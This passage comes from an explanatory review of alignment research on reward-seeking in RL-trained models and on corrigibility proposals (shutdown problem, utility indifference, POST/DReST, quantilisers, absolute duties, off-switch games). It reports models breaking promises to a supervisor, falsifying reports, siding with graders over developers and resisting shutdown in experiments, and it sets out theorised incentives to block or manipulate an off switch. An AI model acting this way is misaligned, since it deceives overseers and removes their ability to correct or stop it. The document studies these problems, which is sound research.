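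The model favours the grader if the first copy uses them more often than the second, and users if it uses them less often.

The two preferences have to conflict because, in earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preferences and models inferred that other parties shared them. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. When they showed GPT-5.5 such a conflict, the model treated it as a test and wrote its code to suit the user.

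To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. However, on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader. The researchers give good reasons to attribute this to that version's training, including that the original model already leaned towards the grader. They also admit that the documents might favour one party in some way they have not noticed.

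They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The tests covered three matters of style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With six pairs of parties, this required 36 separately trained copies of the model at each stage. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each of the other parties grew from the early stages to the late ones. Its leanings changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

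Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
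|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. In one transcript, the late model cited the leadership's view that any broken commitment was a failure. It then wrote that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, made the promise and broke it. A similar difference appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

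The method also detected reward-seeking in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points on one matter of style. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

Responses to users, leaders and the law barely changed, so the increase probably did not happen because the later stages of o3 absorbed the documents better or reasoned for long enough to remember them. Either of those would be expected to strengthen the other responses too. A better reason for caution is that the increase was clear on short programming exercises and the promise-breaking task, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks. The results also come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how the released model would behave.

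In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in another model, Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning did not make Olmo more of a reward-seeker in this test.

These results fit Turner's argument if one reads it as claiming only that reinforcement learning need not create a desire for reward, as Olmo and the early stage of o3 suggest. But the late stage of o3 is strong evidence against the broader claim that trained systems do not pursue reward. At that stage, the model acted on its beliefs about its grader even when these conflicted with what it believed its developers wanted. The experiment cannot show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues use a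 definition that deliberately covers both.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A theory of which goals training selects should explain why o3 changed and Olmo did not. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for this purpose. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* offers a more specific hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

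The simplest equation for this kind of selection comes from evolutionary biology. If a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, then in each round of training

change in p = learning rate × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

A trait that does not affect reward stays as common as it was. A trait that increases reward spreads, but slowly while it is rare, because p(1 − p) is about 2,500 times smaller when p is one in 10,000 than when it is one half. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the model's starting point. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise describes a "rich-get-richer" effect and studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning influence the outcome.

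Training on varied tasks can make a general method more common than specialised ones, even if the general method starts out much rarer. Suppose that a model solves one kind of programming exercise by a specialised habit on one attempt in 100 and by reasoning about the grader on one attempt in 10,000. Both methods earn full reward, and each round of training doubles the weight of any method that earned it. After eight rounds on this kind of exercise, the habit is still 100 times as common. Suppose instead that the eight rounds are spread over eight kinds of exercise, each with its own, equally common habit. Each habit's weight then doubles once, but the weight of reasoning about the grader doubles eight times, because it works on every kind. Reasoning about the grader ends up 1.28 times as common as the habit for each kind of exercise.

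*Physics of RL* supports its hypothesis with a more developed toy model. In this model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

These calculations assume that what a model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the next, which is the weakest part of the argument. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 task sequences, observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how their behaviour generalised. A grader may be salient in a programming exercise with visible tests and much less so in an ordinary conversation. This could explain why o3's reward-seeking grew more on some tasks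 than on others, although Højmark and colleagues say they do not know why.

The length of training may also matter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and confirms this in a small grid world, where regret fell in sudden steps. If large models learn the same way, a test early in training could miss a goal that appears later.

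Knowing that a model seeks reward also allows a more specific prediction about power. A model that seeks a high score on its current task has little use for resources it could get only after the task ends, but it has reason to influence the grader if it can. Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process. A model that seeks approval to protect some other goal has a longer horizon, and may stop pleasing its graders once they can no longer affect that goal.

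## Constraining an optimising agent

An expected utility maximiser ranks every pair of options, looks for the best one, will give up some of any goal for enough of another, and treats its utility function as settled. Designers can try to constrain the agent by changing any of these assumptions. Most of their proposals first consider whether the agent would let people switch it off.

### The shutdown problem

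Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even when it has an incentive to resist. They studied a small part of this, the *shutdown problem*. The task is to find a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
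- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or get others to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%.

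*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe. The task was harmless, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was necessary. But *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's prompt.

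Thorstad also questions the theorems about shutdown. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with the shutdown button unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that would like to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and may take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. This is a good reply for agents that do care, but Thornley and others want a safeguard for cases in which training has failed to make an agent care.

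### Making the agent indifferent

The obvious solution is to give the agent its normal utility function while the button is unpressed and one that rewards shutting down once someone presses it. Suppose the delivery robot expects a utility of 10 from its work and c from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The robot can block the corridor to the button, which reduces this chance to 10% but also reduces the utility from its work by 1.

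If c is 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and blocking the corridor is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the robot blocks it. If c is 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13 and giving up 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 90% is worth 15.3, so the robot has an incentive to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to alarm people into pressing it. Setting c to 10 removes both incentives, but only until the robot's prospects change.

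*Utility indifference*, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payoff automatically. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

The first term compensates the agent for the work it can no longer do, and the second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down, so its expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will shut down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal utility to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will.

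This certainty causes two problems. The first is that the agent has no reason to pass on its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and a stop command would take an extra minute to write. The agent will leave the command out, however much damage the machinery would do after a shutdown, because the correction compensates the agent for that damage.

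The other problem is that the agent tries to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. In a more realistic setting, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

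Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical situations might solve the coin problem. They considered the machinery problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but the agent still acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent should want to keep its shutdown switch even if it can modify itself. The indifferent agent does not meet this standard, since it would delete its shutdown code if that made it run slightly faster. Further training could also remove the shutdown behaviour, because any gain in ordinary performance would outweigh its loss.

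Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown and would search for methods that the penalties do not cover. They compare this approach to repairing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose the opposite approach of making shutdown the agent's goal, so that it does useful work to get people to switch it off. They argue that this can address the worry that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off.

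### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Balancing is delicate because the agent's preferences are complete. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between runs, or *trajectories*, that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. This proposal is called "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST).

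Suppose a short run is worth 2 and a long run 10. Resisting shutdown lowers either value by 1 but raises the chance of a long run from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Short run | Long run | Chance of a long run | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Resist shutdown | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.2 |

An expected utility maximiser resists shutdown, because resisting has an expected utility of 8.2 and allowing shutdown has an expected utility of 6. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Allowing shutdown is better by 1 in both comparisons, so the agent allows it.

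Getting from POST to this result requires the further assumption that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, an agent sent to fetch either of two identical coffees would not bribe the barista to improve its chance of getting the one on the right. "No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random, so given a choice between a guaranteed short run and a guaranteed long one, it would pick each some of the time. It would be alarming if the agent also chose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent never considers any length of run impossible, so its real choices are between gambles, as in the table.

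It follows that the agent never resists shutdown if it has an alternative that allows shutdown, is better for some length of run and is no worse for any other. Thornley expects this to cover almost every situation, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goals. The agent can still be ambitious. With a few more assumptions, it maximises expected utility as if nothing it did could affect how long it runs. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. If it gives short and long runs equal weight, it will wait for the $3.

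The guarantee has gaps. An agent might build a factory over the shutdown button just because the site is convenient. It might also regard successful resistance as a sign of its own strength. If this raised the value of a long run after resisting from 9 to 12, resisting would be worse for short runs (1 against 2) but better for long ones (12 against 10). If the agent weighted the two equally, it would resist. Thornley thinks such cases will be rare, partly because a long run without resisting would also be good news, suggesting that people are willing to leave the agent alone.

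The agent can also be reckless. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's account by working or $2 by stealing, and will add another $100 if nobody shuts it down first. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, and working makes it only 1% likely. On average, working yields $100 and stealing yields $3. But stealing yields $1 more than working whether the run is short or long, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law.

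The problem of managing the news also arises here. Before the agent learns whether a long run would be profitable, it may want to build a machine that will resist shutdown only if a long run would be profitable. This would raise the average value of long runs, which is all the agent considers. Thornley argues that the resources needed to build the machine will usually deter the agent, and that it would choose the method requiring the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

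### Training and its cost

Training for POST requires a reward that encourages random choice between run lengths. The DReST method puts an agent in the same environment many times and reduces its reward each time it repeats a run length. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then perform as well as possible for that length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents that moved around small grids.

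*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) extended the method to neural networks. Its agents collected coins on a grid and could delay shutdown by stepping on a certain square. On new grids, agents trained with an ordinary reward did not randomise how long they ran before shutdown. DReST agents scored about 0.75 bits for randomness, where an even split between two lengths scores 1. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% compared with 64% to 67%. The researchers suggest that the randomness kept these agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

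They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between good and bad outcomes of short and long runs. Before training, Qwen chose a long run 99.5% of the time. After training, both models chose long runs about half the time and almost never picked the worse outcome for either length.

A harder test used gambles, which had not appeared in training. In one, the model was writing a speech that would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 40% chance of a late shutdown. The model could raise this chance to 70%, which would increase the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lower the speech's score by 1 whether shutdown came early or late.

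| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing it was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

This is encouraging because the models applied what they had learned to a new kind of choice. But the theory predicts a probability of zero, and an agent that gave something up to delay its shutdown 30% of the time would not be safe. Llama also generalised too broadly, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score for every length of run.

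Thorstad objects that the usefulness measure in these experiments misses a large loss. A POST agent that can choose between a short run worth 2 and a long run worth 10 picks each half the time and averages 6. If the long run were worth 1,000, it would still pick the short one half the time. Its usefulness score would be perfect in both cases, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference between this score and overall performance, and plan to test the latter. Thornley's argument about gambles answers part of the objection, since a POST agent can still make long-term investments. But it will not spend anything to get more time, even when its owner would like it to continue. In the example with runs worth 2 and 10, the owner loses 2.2 units of expected utility as a result.

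Money pumps give a competent agent no reason to complete these preferences, as long as it follows Thornley's rule about options it has already turned down. Further training is a bigger threat to the preferences. Agents trained with ordinary rewards showed no randomness in their choice of run length, so a later round of ordinary training could well undo the effect of DReST. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good values, because it is simple and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

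POST also gives an agent no reason to put resources into off switches for the machines it builds, which is much the same flaw that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. Exact copies of the agent would at least share its preferences, and Thornley argues that training a different kind of successor would be difficult for the agent and easy for people to notice.

### Limiting the search

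Another option is to leave the agent's preferences alone and limit how hard it searches. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the *quantiliser* as an alternative to a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the proposal with the example of an AI system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a quantiliser as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution should be one that people trust, such as the actions a careful human might take.

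Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ways in which a human courier might deliver a parcel, and 10 of them would cause serious harm. The courier causes harm with probability 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the best 100. Even if all 10 harmful plans are among them, it causes harm with probability 0.1. A maximiser would cause harm for certain if one of the 10 ranked first. In general,

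expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it makes the expected harm at most 1/q times as large. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put in the utility function.

But the bound is useful only if harm is rare enough under the base distribution. A 0.1 probability of catastrophe is far too high, and at q = 0.001 the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound also covers only a single choice. A quantiliser that makes ten independent choices, each with a 0.1 chance of harm, has about a 65% chance of causing harm at least once. It could choose a whole plan at once instead, but the base distribution would then have to be safe for whole plans. Some actions are also harmless only while they are rare. If thousands of copies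 of a trading system draw from the same top 1% of trades, they might cause a crash that no single human trader could.

The most serious limitation of quantilisers is that their bound on harm becomes weak for difficult tasks. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding it. The bound then allows up to a billion times the baseline harm. Quantilisers are therefore best suited to doing somewhat better than people at tasks that people can already do.

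A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to sample N actions from the base distribution and take the best. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most N, so 100 samples give the same bound as q = 0.01. The commenter also notes that developers already penalise language models in training for moving too far from an earlier version. This is similar, but it limits the average difference rather than the increase in each action's probability. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from its base distribution of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A limit of 6.6 bits would let a system raise the probability of a harmful action from 0.001 to about 0.75, whereas the quantiliser could raise it only to 0.1.

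A quantiliser can still favour power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems about retargetable agents to quantilisers whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. Quantilising protects against power-seeking and self-modification when these actions are rare in the base distribution. For example, if a human engineer would replace the system with an unrestricted maximiser once in 100,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 and the engineer's behaviour as its base distribution would do so at most once in 1,000.

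Further training can break the quantiliser's guarantee, because ordinary reinforcement learning keeps making better-rewarded actions more likely and nothing limits the increase to a factor of 1/q. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. For now, the guarantee is easiest to obtain from a program that samples from a fixed model and ranks the results, as long as nobody then trains the model on the top-ranked ones.

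### Absolute constraints

A designer can also forbid some actions outright. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes agents that compare options first by how badly they breach certain duties, such as the duty not to kill, and consider other goals only to break ties. Such an agent violates the continuity axiom, because no gain in its other goals, such as curing any number of headaches, can make up for a worse breach.

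Barrington applies this to shutdown. The agent may prefer to keep running, but it has a duty not to interfere with the button and another to comply when someone presses it. Nobody has to balance the value of shutting down against that of continuing. Barrington admits that the agent would look for loopholes in its duties, so the designers must specify the duties precisely and successfully train the agent to follow them. Soares and colleagues warned about this situation with their toaster example, since the agent still wants something that its duties prevent.

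The rule is hard to apply when harm is only probable. If it forbids only certain killing, the agent may take a 99% risk of killing someone. If it forbids any risk at all, the delivery robot can never leave its charging station, because it might knock someone down the stairs. Barrington solves this by rounding the expected violation. If the agent rounds to the nearest 0.001 deaths, a trip with a 0.0004 chance of killing someone counts as zero, so the robot may go if the delivery is worth it. A trip with a 0.0006 chance counts as 0.001, so the robot must stay where it is if staying is safe.

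Rounding the expected number of deaths works better than ignoring small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, so the agent cannot round it away. But the agent could split a large risk into small ones that each round to zero. Ten trips with 0.0004 expected deaths each, for example, add up to 0.004. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent's past risks add up. A fleet of 1,000 robots could still cause 0.4 expected deaths in one round of trips while each robot stayed within its own limit, so the limit would have to apply to the whole fleet.

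Rounding also leads to choices that violate the independence axiom. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with a bullet in one of its 100 chambers. If the bullet is in chamber 1, firing will kill her but save many other people. If it is anywhere else, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but none to save lives. He should not fire if he knows the bullet is in chamber 1, nor if he knows it is elsewhere. But if he does not know, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should fire for the chance of saving the others.

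Barrington argues that agents like this are not irrational and would face no pressure from their environment to become maximisers. Whether they would keep their duties when modifying themselves depends on how the duties are worded. A duty not to kill today does not stop an agent from deleting the duty for tomorrow, so the duties must also cover what the agent's later versions and successors do. Training such agents is also difficult because reinforcement learning combines everything into a single number. In practice, developers would have to use a large but finite penalty for violating a duty, which a large enough reward could still outweigh.

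### Agents that are unsure of their goal

An agent might accept correction because it does not know exactly what it should be doing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *off-switch game*, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or let a person choose between allowing the action and switching the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always knows whether the plan is good, letting them decide is worth 6 on average, because they will block the plan when it is bad.

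Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Letting them decide is still worth 4, so the robot defers. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring only 7.5. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot prefers deferring to acting only while it is more likely than the person to be wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for a robot that learns from a person's choices what they want. The robot always remains under the person's supervision if the person is fully rational, but if the person sometimes errs, the robot remains under supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue against systems that make a single best guess about human preferences.

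They also find a use for the person's incomplete preferences. Developers usually train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they cannot compare the two. Someone who cannot compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot would treat this as a mistake, and it has no reason to defer to a person who seems to be wrong half the time. Allowing people to say they cannot compare the answers would prevent this misunderstanding, and developers could make this change whatever they think of the rest of the theory.

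Uncertainty is an unreliable constraint because learning removes it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. Once it has learned all it can about colours, it has no further reason to defer to humans. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection in 2015. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction may be unsure which drugs work best and still resist when its programmers try to stop it from drugging people. Further training would usually make such a system more certain, so its willingness to defer could fade as it became more capable.

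Benavoli and colleagues therefore add a rule for shutdown itself. They show that a utility function that adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of the task cannot make a robot both useful and willing to shut down. Instead, the robot should rank obedience to the person's current instruction above everything else, as Barrington's agent ranks its duties. This fits what the person wants, because they prefer the robot to stop when they say "stop" and to continue when they say "continue". But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, so some form of rounding would be necessary here too.

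Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. If people can override the agent, it is less likely to achieve its goal, so it gains from making an override less likely. This is true even if the goal is human welfare. If 1,000 people out of eight billion control the override, manipulating them affects about one person in eight million, so the harm barely changes the result if the goal adds up everyone's welfare.

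Clark's argument assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply to Thornley's agents, and Clark accepts that an agent unsure of its goal may defer. This supports both approaches as ways of removing the incentive, but it does not show that training can produce either kind of agent or that the agent would stay that way under further training. Clark also gives a reason for an agent to accept oversight even when it is certain of its goal. If it expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal, it has something to lose by manipulating them. This reason could remain after the agent has learned what people want, but it would weaken if the agent came to trust its own checks more than theirs.
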